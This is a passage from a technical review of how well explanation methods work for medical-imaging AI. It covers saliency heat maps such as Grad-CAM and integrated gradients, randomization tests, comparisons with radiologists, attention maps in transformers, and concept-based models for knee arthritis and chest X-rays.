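In these formulas, y is the score for the finding before the sigmoid, Aₖ,ᵢⱼ is the value at row i, column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in the map.

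Suppose a network has two feature maps with four cells each. The gradients average (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.5 for the first map and −0.5 for the second.

| Part of the film | Map 1 value (gradient) | Map 2 value (gradient) | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 (0.8) | 0 (−0.2) | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 2 (0.4) | 1 (−0.6) | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
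| Lower left | 0 (0.4) | 4 (−0.8) | 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 (0.4) | 2 (−0.4) | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 | 0 |

The heat map would be bright in the upper left, faint in the upper right and blank in the lower half. But the lower left influenced the result as strongly as the upper left, only against the finding rather than for it. Removing the negative values makes the lower left look the same as a region that had no influence.

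Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values to show only what supports the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, negative regions for "cat" probably belong to the dog, and keeping them made the maps less accurate at locating objects. In a pneumonia classifier, a negative region may be a patch of healthy-looking lung that lowered the score, and a radiologist might well want to know about it.

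In a network like CheXNet, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map and proportional to that map's final weight. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same heat map as CAM, but with the negative values removed.

### Why the map cannot outline a nodule

DenseNet-121, the network inside CheXNet, shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction by the last feature maps, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels produces a map of 7 by 7 cells. On a standard film about 35 cm wide and 43 cm tall, each cell covers about 5 by 6 cm. A lung nodule 1 cm across fills less than 3% of one cell.

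The software smooths the 49 squares as it enlarges the map, turning them into a soft, rounded blob that can look as if it follows something in the lung. The blob's edges come from the smoothing and contain no information about the nodule's size or shape. The blob may not even be centered on the nodule, since each square's value also depends on pixels outside that square.

One of CheXNet's published examples shows a nodule in the left lung. A map like this can direct a radiologist to the right part of the lung but can't show which of two neighboring spots the network responded to. Larger input images help a little. Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks on 320-pixel images, which gave DenseNet-121 a 10-by-10 map with cells of about 3.5 by 4.3 cm.

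### Gradients, baselines and covered patches

Other methods produce finer maps. The simplest calculates the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change in brightness would change the score most. But if a lung is already so cloudy that more cloudiness would barely raise the score, the gradient there is close to zero, so the map can miss the cloudiness even though it may be the main reason for the result.

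Integrated gradients deals with this problem by starting from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, and changing it gradually into the real image x. It adds up the gradients along the way:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

S is the score, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The choice of baseline affects the heat map. With a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit however much it influenced the score. This is awkward for pneumothorax, because the trapped air looks dark on an X-ray.

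These two methods have several variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image, and XRAI uses integrated gradients to score whole regions instead of individual pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting detailed map by the coarse Grad-CAM map.

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls, so it needs no gradients. Saporta and colleagues moved a 40-pixel square across 320-pixel images, which takes 64 extra runs per film. The method is easy to understand and directly tests influence. However, a film with a blank square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the square itself rather than the tissue it hides.

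### Tests with random weights

Replacing all of a classifier's learned weights with random numbers erases what it learned about disease. A heat map that explained its earlier answers should then change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to a network that classified everyday photographs. They randomized its layers one at a time, from last to first, and compared the maps at each stage.

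When the team randomized the model's layers, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients fell in between: the positive and negative values soon stopped matching the original ones, but a person could still recognize the outline of the bird in the photograph after several layers had been randomized.

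In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorize them. Guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image. The team also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model, and some looked strikingly similar. On a chest X-ray, a map that traced the ribs and the border of the heart could therefore look anatomically informed even if it only reflected edges in the image.

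*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this. It found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes if the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. A test on chest X-rays supports that objection. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues randomized networks that detected pneumothorax and pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed on both. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Integrated gradients failed on both.

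A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that passed on photographs, or on pneumonia, will pass on another finding. Even if it does pass, that shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, and the map could still represent it poorly.

### Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the eight methods located disease. They treated each pixel of a map as a prediction and compared it with experts' outlines of pneumothorax or boxes around pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. For comparison, they trained two neural networks to locate disease, a U-Net on the outlines and a RetinaNet on the boxes. They also averaged all the experts' markings in the training and validation data into a single map, which they used for every patient.

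| | Pneumothorax (246 test cases) | Pneumonia (601 test cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI clearly outperformed the average map, which does not use the patient's film. Disease tends to appear in similar places, so a map can look fairly good without responding to the individual patient. However, XRAI failed the randomization test on both tasks.

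The team then trained the same type of network twice and compared the two sets of maps. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the pneumothorax maps scored between 0.176 for SmoothGrad and 0.643 for XRAI, while two separately trained U-Nets scored 0.976. Maps from two different types of network usually agreed even less. These scores are hard to interpret because two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and faithful maps should then differ. But a radiologist would have a practical problem if the red patch moved after a routine software update while the diagnosis stayed the same.

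Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, which served as the correct answers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The team scored both the saliency maps and the second group of radiologists against the correct outlines, using two measures. Overlap was the area shared by the two outlines divided by the total area they covered. Hit rate was the share of findings for which the hottest point of the map, or the point the radiologist marked, fell inside the correct outline.

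Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but on average its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were the hardest, as expected from such a coarse map. For consolidation and atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did. Radiologists often drew different boundaries themselves, and their highest average overlap was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

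### When the map and the outline disagree

Accurate classifiers didn't always produce heat maps that highlighted the right region. Saporta and colleagues' classifier detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of its map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

A result like this has at least two possible explanations. The classifier may have responded to the device while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place, or the map may be accurate and the classifier may have used something else, such as other signs that the patient is seriously ill. Both faults can also occur together. Saporta and colleagues stressed that overlap scores can't distinguish between these possibilities. An accurate map would expose a bad classifier, but an inaccurate one might lead a hospital to reject a good classifier.

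In an October 2026 study, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumor in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. For pituitary tumors, accuracy was above 94%, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumor less than 13% of the time. Earlier researchers had predicted tumor type in this collection from information outside the tumor, including how people had selected the images. The maps may therefore have correctly shown that the networks relied on areas outside the tumor, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

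The team also tried a training method that rewards a network for producing consistent maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The hit rate over all three tumor types rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of heat inside the tumor rose from 11% to 18%. The team also ran three tests of faithfulness, which hid or restored parts of the image in the order that the map ranked them. Results improved on one test, got worse on another and didn't change on the third. The maps had become more plausible without clearly becoming more faithful. The study covered only one dataset and one type of network, but its results are a reason to be careful with products trained to produce attractive maps.

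### The same region for different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful map would only give a location. Suppose the map for the film with a score of 0.62 highlights the right lower lung in red. The red patch would look the same whether the network had responded to the haziness of pneumonia, an old scar, a wire lying across the chest or a grainy texture from one type of scanner.

Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that their map could locate a cat in a photograph but was too coarse to show why the network had called it a "tiger cat". They added fine detail from guided backpropagation to bring out features such as the stripes, but this was one of the combinations that later failed the 2018 randomization test.

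Chest drains make heat maps particularly difficult to interpret because a drain often runs through the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung. One would expect the map to highlight that area whether the network detects pneumothorax or drains. Arun and colleagues added that much of the tube may lie outside the outline that experts draw around the pneumothorax. A faithful map of a drain detector would then get a low localization score, which someone might mistake for a fault in the map.

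Some influences on the result aren't confined to any region of the image. The overall sharpness or contrast of a film can reveal which hospital it came from, and networks can predict a patient's race even from small fragments of an X-ray. A heat map colors particular regions, so it can't show a property of the entire image in a way that anyone would recognize.

Heat maps can also fail to alert a radiologist to a missed tumor. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) describes cancers that a basic network had confidently classified as normal, where Grad-CAM showed no relevant activation. The paper acknowledges that Grad-CAM shows where a model focuses but not why it makes a decision. Even so, it treats heat over a tumor as confirmation that another network had focused on the disease, which the heat's location alone can't establish.

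### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A map might still reveal a shortcut that sits in an obviously wrong place. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty. Other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They confirmed that networks trained on these images relied on the shortcut by adding it to new images and checking that the prediction changed.

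The study tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, all four methods marked it. The similarity between their maps and an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. The methods also tended to mark the tag when the network did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A tag has sharp edges and high contrast, which may be enough to make some methods mark it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

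If someone doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at films without one, the maps can't reveal it. On these films, maps from the faulty and normal networks differed somewhat for three of the four methods. But nobody can tell from a difference between two maps which network is faulty, and a hospital normally has only one network.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For the faulty classifier, people shown SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The median was 4 among people given no explanation. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the classifier.

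*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare types of explanation on this task. A suitable statistical comparison can find a signal in an explanation that a person would miss. This would help a developer who has the time and data to make the comparison, but it would be much less useful to a radiologist looking at one film.

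### Vision transformers

The experiments so far mostly used convolutional networks. Many newer systems use a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch influences the others. A common version, ViT-B/16, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so it divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid. A map of the attention weights is therefore finer than CheXNet's 7-by-7 map.

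*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, March 2025) tested ViT-B/16 on bowel polyps, breast tumors, inflammation of the esophagus and bone abnormalities. Medical experts drew boxes on 50 positive images of each kind. Grad-CAM usually did worst. On breast MRI, its hottest point fell inside the box in 0% to 12% of images, depending on how the team had prepared the network, compared with 18% to 52% for attention maps. A method designed for transformers that traces relevance backwards through all the layers usually gave the best overlap with the boxes.

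Their results also show that hit rates can be misleading. On the esophagus images, a network trained from scratch classified only 69% of images correctly, but its attention map hit the box 98% of the time. A network first trained on everyday photographs classified 85% correctly, but its map hit the box only 88% of the time. The boxes covered large areas, so almost any map could hit them.

Seven months later, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) was much more favorable to Grad-CAM. On blood cell and breast ultrasound images, Grad-CAM gave the most faithful and precise maps when combined with DINO, a method of training on unlabeled images. The two studies used different images and compared Grad-CAM with different alternatives, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a developer who read only one could draw the wrong general conclusion.

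The test itself is one reason for such differences. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven methods on a transformer for breast MRI. They removed patches from each scan in the order the map ranked them, highest first, and tracked the classifier's confidence. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a low score. They removed a patch either by replacing it with a fixed brightness or by making the transformer ignore it (attention masking).

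| Order of removal | Score with black patches | Score with attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

The saliency maps looked little better than a random order when tested with black patches, but much better than random when tested with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues attributed the first result to how strange the altered images looked, which probably reduced the classifier's confidence whichever patches were missing. They considered masking more reliable. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on three categories, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to a stronger one. The choice of test probably still matters with a stronger classifier, since a vendor could truthfully report either result.

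Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words, also use attention. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered each of 256 squares of a chest X-ray in turn and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They compared these changes with the model's attention map. For the medical model MedGemma, the correlation was −0.098, so squares with more attention tended to have slightly less influence. On a second set of X-rays, it was +0.061. Both correlations are so close to zero that the attention maps were almost useless for finding the influential parts of the image.

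For another model, LLaVA-RAD, the correlation was positive (0.137). But LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text of the question, so its map highlighted parts of an image that barely affected its answers.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also ran two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers as controls and concluded that these passed tests that the vision-language models failed. The contrast is weaker on localization than this conclusion suggests, since 20.9% of the heat in the DenseNet classifier's Grad-CAM map fell inside radiologists' outlines, compared with 21.4% in MedGemma's best map. The covered-square experiment is stronger evidence against attention maps.

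### Convincing maps for wrong answers

A radiologist who sees a heat map usually wants to know whether to believe the result beside it. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps help answer that question. They trained two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16, on NIH films, then tested them on other NIH films and on films from Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about individual findings.

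On 520 findings, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the true outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who located the same findings placed their points inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

The team then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the concentration is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. For the DenseNet, the median concentrations were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect positive results. The table gives the AUC for ranking correct positive results above incorrect ones, using either the map's concentration or a much simpler signal, the distance between the classifier's score and its threshold.

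| Test films | Concentration of the map on the chest | Distance of the score from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Combining the map with the classifier's confidence improved error detection trivially at best, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's error detection worse. More concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the NIH, but less likely to in Hanoi. The transformer's maps predicted errors at close to chance level at all three sites. LIME and SHAP, which don't rely on Grad-CAM's formula, gave similar results.

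When a classifier wrongly detects pneumonia with high confidence, the cause is usually something in the lung that resembles pneumonia. The heat map therefore correctly highlights the lung, as it would for a real case.

The measure is crude, though, because the chest region included both lungs and the heart. A map that highlighted the wrong lung would have scored as well as one that highlighted the correct lung. A radiologist could notice that difference, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps. The experiment is strong evidence that clinicians should not be reassured just because the heat falls inside the chest, but it is weaker evidence about what an expert could learn from the exact position.

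### What developers can still learn from maps

Defenders of heat maps can accept most of these results and still argue that the maps help developers find gross faults. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM helped them identify bias in a dataset, and that untrained people could use its maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. If hundreds of maps for a pneumonia classifier highlight the corner where technicians put the metal marker, the developer has good reason to investigate.

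Developers can make much better use of heat maps than clinicians can. They can look at many films at once, so an occasional misleading map matters less. They can also test a suspicion with an experiment, as the COVID-19 researchers did when they swapped the markers between two films. Such tests are necessary because a map may mark an object that the network doesn't use, as the planted tags showed. A radiologist with one patient and one map usually can't compare many films or run an experiment.

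Heat maps work best for catching faults that are visible, confined to one place and familiar enough for someone to recognize. They give little protection against errors caused by blur, scanner texture or a drain that overlaps the disease in the image.

### Models trained to draw boxes or outlines

A network trained to locate disease is better than a heat map at showing a radiologist where the disease is. In the comparison by Arun and colleagues, the U-Net and the RetinaNet both beat the best saliency map. Neither network was close to perfect, but the team recommended using such networks whenever location is the desired output.

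The main disadvantage of a network like U-Net is that experts must outline the disease on thousands of films to train it. A classifier can learn from labels that software extracts from existing reports. Saporta and colleagues gave this difference as the reason researchers and companies so often train a classifier and add a heat map afterwards.

An outline also marks the supposed location of the pneumothorax, which a radiologist can check against the film, whereas a saliency map describes the classifier, so the film alone can't confirm it. If a product used one network to produce the score of 0.62 and another to draw the outline, the outline could be perfectly accurate without indicating why the first network produced that score. Even a single network that does both could learn to detect a pneumothorax from the presence of the drain.

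## Explanations through clinical concepts, similar cases and altered images

A doctor explaining a diagnosis of severe knee arthritis usually names signs, such as a narrow joint space or bone spurs, and may compare the X-ray with an earlier patient's. A heat map gives only a location. Researchers have tried to explain classifiers in terms closer to a doctor's by using clinical concepts, showing similar cases, and altering an image until the classifier's diagnosis changes. A concept is a property with a clinical name, such as "joint space narrowing".

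### Testing a finished network for a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, or "testing with concept activation vectors". This post-hoc method works on a trained network that never received labels for the concept being tested. One of the paper's examples was diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that doctors grade from 0 to 4 using photographs of the back of the eye.

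Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network's grades depend on microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The analyst collects photographs that show microaneurysms and a random set for comparison, then records the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network produces for each photograph. A linear classifier learns a boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the microaneurysm activations.

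The analyst can now calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a particular grade. For a photograph x, the formula is:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations, h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for the grade, and ∇h is the gradient of that score with respect to the activations. If a layer has only two activations, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), then S = 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. S is positive, so a step towards "microaneurysms" raises the score.

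The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which S is positive:

TCAV = (images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images in the class)

If S is positive for 80 of 100 grade 1 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that has very little effect can still score 0.8. The score also depends on the layer where it is calculated. In a network like CheXNet, the last layer only weights and adds up the features, so the gradient there is the same for every film and the score can only be 0 or 1.

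Even a meaningless collection of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different comparison images and rejected any concept whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. A later study of the same disease, *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024), used 20 comparison sets for each concept.

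For grade 4, the most severe, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a high score to microaneurysms, as expected, but also to a category of aneurysms that is more common at grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which is consistent with the second score. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give that category of aneurysms less weight. TCAV could not do this, since it only measures a network.

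Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained networks on photographs with captions, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the text. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. This is good evidence that TCAV can be faithful, though the photographs showed things like taxis and cucumbers, not medical images. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

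A concept vector may also encode features other than the concept it is named after. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed suits and ties. If most of the microaneurysm photographs came from one camera, the vector could partly encode that camera's characteristics, and an analyst could mistake the model's sensitivity to the camera for sensitivity to the disease.

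TCAV is of little use to a clinician assessing one patient. The software could display S for a single photograph, but the clinician couldn't confirm it by looking at the photograph, because S describes the network's internal calculations. An auditor with hundreds of graded photographs can learn much more, such as which sign probably leads the network to overstate the severity of mild disease.

### Building the concepts into the model

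Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took a different approach and made the network predict the concepts first. One part of the model, g, turns the image x into a score for each concept. A second part, f, turns those scores into the diagnosis:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The second part receives nothing but the concept scores, which is why the design is called a bottleneck.

The team tried it on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the project whose images were also used for the predictions about beans and beer. The data covered 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had graded each knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, the standard measure of arthritis on an X-ray. The model used ten concepts: joint space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) at four places each.

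Developers can train g, which predicts the concepts from the image, and f, which predicts the grade from the concepts, in several ways. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' concept labels. In sequential training, g is trained first and f learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts, where the developer chooses λ.

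| Model | Error in the arthritis grade | Average error in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 |

These are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes. The team merged the two lowest grades, so the grade runs from 0 to 3, and measured the concepts in standard deviations. All three bottleneck models predicted the grade about as well as the ordinary network. The ordinary network does not output concepts, so the team trained linear classifiers to extract them from its activations, much as TCAV does. The higher error in predicting concepts this way suggests that the network's activations represented them less clearly, which is a problem for anyone trying to find clinical concepts in a model that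 has already been trained.

### Correcting one concept

Here is how a correction might work, with an invented formula in place of the small neural network that the team used for f:

grade = 0.2 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

If the model scores a knee at 2 for narrowing and 1 for bone spurs, the grade is 0.2 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.2, which rounds to 2. A radiologist decides from the X-ray that the narrowing is only mild and changes its score to 1. The grade falls to 1.4, which rounds to 1. On the original scale, the knee has gone from grade 3 to grade 2. This could affect treatment because, according to *Knee-xRAI* (2026), surgeons typically consider a total knee replacement only at grade 3 or above.

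Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinicians took part. A computer replaced the model's scores with the radiologists' stored labels, starting with the concept that had helped most in earlier tests. The team suggested that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but said more careful human studies would be needed to confirm this.

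Of the methods discussed here, this one lets a clinician check the most about a single patient. The radiologist can compare each concept score with the X-ray and see exactly how correcting a score changes the grade. It works particularly well for arthritis because visible signs define the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. It would be much less useful for a five-year cancer risk score, because a radiologist could correct the breast density but still could not verify the risk.

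*Knee-xRAI* provides more recent evidence that a model can depend on the right concept. When its developers withheld the information on joint space narrowing, the share of grade 4 knees the model identified correctly fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%. This dependence is desirable because loss of joint space defines these grades.

The system was much worse at grading bone spurs. For spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone, its agreement with the human labels was 0.67 on the validation images but only 0.10 on the 75 test images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A concept score is itself the output of a classifier, so it has the same problems as any other classifier output. A radiologist can catch a wrong score by looking at the bone, but needs to know which scores may be unreliable, and learning that takes testing on many patients.

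### The cost of concepts

Somebody has to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive when radiologists do it. Even in the unusually well-labeled knee collection, radiologists had assessed most of the signs only in participants with arthritis in at least one knee, so the researchers assumed that everyone else had none of them. They also dropped eight of the 18 available signs, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. The model therefore can't report cysts, and a radiologist who sees one has no score to correct.

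Using clinical concepts can reduce the amount of training data a model needs, which partly offsets the work of labelling them. On knee images, a concept bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it.

The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested the same design on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing color. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 17.5% of photographs, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for the other two methods. The attributes left out some information that helps to identify a bird. Many diagnoses probably resemble the bird task more than the knee task, because a network may use a subtle texture that has no clinical name. A developer can let some information bypass the concepts to recover the lost accuracy, but the bypass may carry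 the same information as a concept, so a radiologist who corrects that concept no longer fully controls its effect.

Concepts might also protect against shortcuts. The team pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. The bottleneck models did better because each attribute, such as a black wing, appeared on many backgrounds during training. Concepts might protect less well against a hospital's marker on its films. If one hospital has more pneumonia, its films will also show more consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), so the marker would predict the concept as well as the diagnosis.

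### Leakage

A more worrying failure is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information that their names do not describe. Suppose training both parts of a model together leads it to add 0.03 to its score for joint space narrowing whenever a hospital's marker is on the film. The screen rounds the score to 1.0 with or without the marker, but the second part of the model receives 1.00 or 1.03 and can use the difference to adjust the grade. A radiologist would see a sensible explanation for a grade that depends partly on the marker.

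Koh and colleagues trained a model that may illustrate the problem. They set λ to 0.01, which made concept accuracy matter much less in training than grade accuracy. When they replaced the model's concept scores with the correct ones, its error increased slightly, which would be surprising if each score measured the concept it was named after. They concluded that the scores were poorly aligned with the real concepts. Leakage is a plausible reason, though the experiment did not measure it directly.

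Independent training removes much of the incentive for leakage because neither part learns to pass extra information to the other. It also gave the lowest error when the researchers corrected all ten concepts, although it did slightly worse with no corrections. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces the hidden information they can carry, but a combination of ten answers can still carry some. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites three papers with "leakage" in their titles.

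A clinician can't detect leakage from one patient's scores, because they look normal. An auditor can replace the scores with correct ones for many patients, as Koh and colleagues did, and check whether the diagnoses get worse.

### Concepts taken from written reports

Researchers can avoid labeling images by hand by taking the concepts from existing radiology reports. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, did this for 40,083 chest X-rays. Their software searched the reports for phrases that radiologists had chosen, and converted them into 11 concepts and six labels, such as pneumonia and heart failure.

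A neural network predicts the concepts from the X-ray. The second part of the model then reasons from diseases to the signs they cause. A radiologist specified which diseases can produce which signs, and training adjusted the strength of each link. The model calculates the probability of a sign as follows:

P(sign) = 1 − (1 − λ) × ∏(1 − η)

In this formula, λ is the chance that the sign appears without any of the listed diseases, η is the strength of the link from one disease, and the product covers the diseases the patient has. Suppose λ is 0.1 for a cloudy patch, and the links are 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.4 for heart failure. The probability of the patch is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for a patient with pneumonia alone and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.73 for a patient with both diseases. To reach a diagnosis, the model calculates how well every combination of diseases explains the predicted signs and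 factors in how common that combination was in the training data.

| Model | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's links between diseases and signs | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Links learned from the data alone | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| Concepts with a decision tree | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.683 | 0.038 |

Here the concepts appear to improve accuracy rather than reduce it. However, the team compared their model with only one ordinary network, of the same type they used to predict the concepts, so the result doesn't show that concepts would improve on the best black boxes. The calibration figures also may not carry over to a hospital, because the researchers removed many normal films to balance the data, and the test films had the same artificial mix.

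The concepts and the diagnoses also came from the same reports. Two of the signs linked to pneumonia are "infection" and "pneumonitis" (inflammation of the lung), which are closer to restating the diagnosis than to describing something a radiologist could point to. Other concepts are much easier for a radiologist to check on the film. For one patient whose report described a "hilar mass" (a mass where the large airways and vessels enter the lung), the model's output listed "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum" as the reasons for suspecting cancer.

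### Concepts found by other AI models

A vision-language model can estimate how well an X-ray matches a phrase such as "enlarged heart" without a radiologist's label, and developers can use these estimates to train a concept bottleneck. Rafferty and colleagues caution that automatically produced concepts often lack a stable clinical meaning. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes refining them with a small number of human annotations, which would still take less work than labeling every image.

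Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that nobody has specified. The autoencoder takes a foundation model's embedding of an image, which is a list of numbers, and converts it into a much longer list of features. It sets all but the most active features to zero, then reconstructs the embedding as closely as it can from those that remain. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something more specific than a number in the embedding does, such as a particular organ.

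In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general one. Ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC and 82.4% of DINOv3's on tasks such as recognizing anatomy.

These percentages are less impressive than they seem. BiomedParse's full embedding had an AUC of 0.907, so 87.8% of it is about 0.80, and random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would recover 55%. An AUC of 0.80 from ten features is still a good result, since the best result from an untrained version of the model was 0.651.

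To name the features, the team selected the 100 from each model that responded most consistently to particular anatomy. They showed the vision-language model MedGemma images that strongly activated each feature and had it write a description. In a separate run, MedGemma ranked the right description first out of five for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance. No radiologist checked the descriptions, and they covered only the features most likely to make sense.

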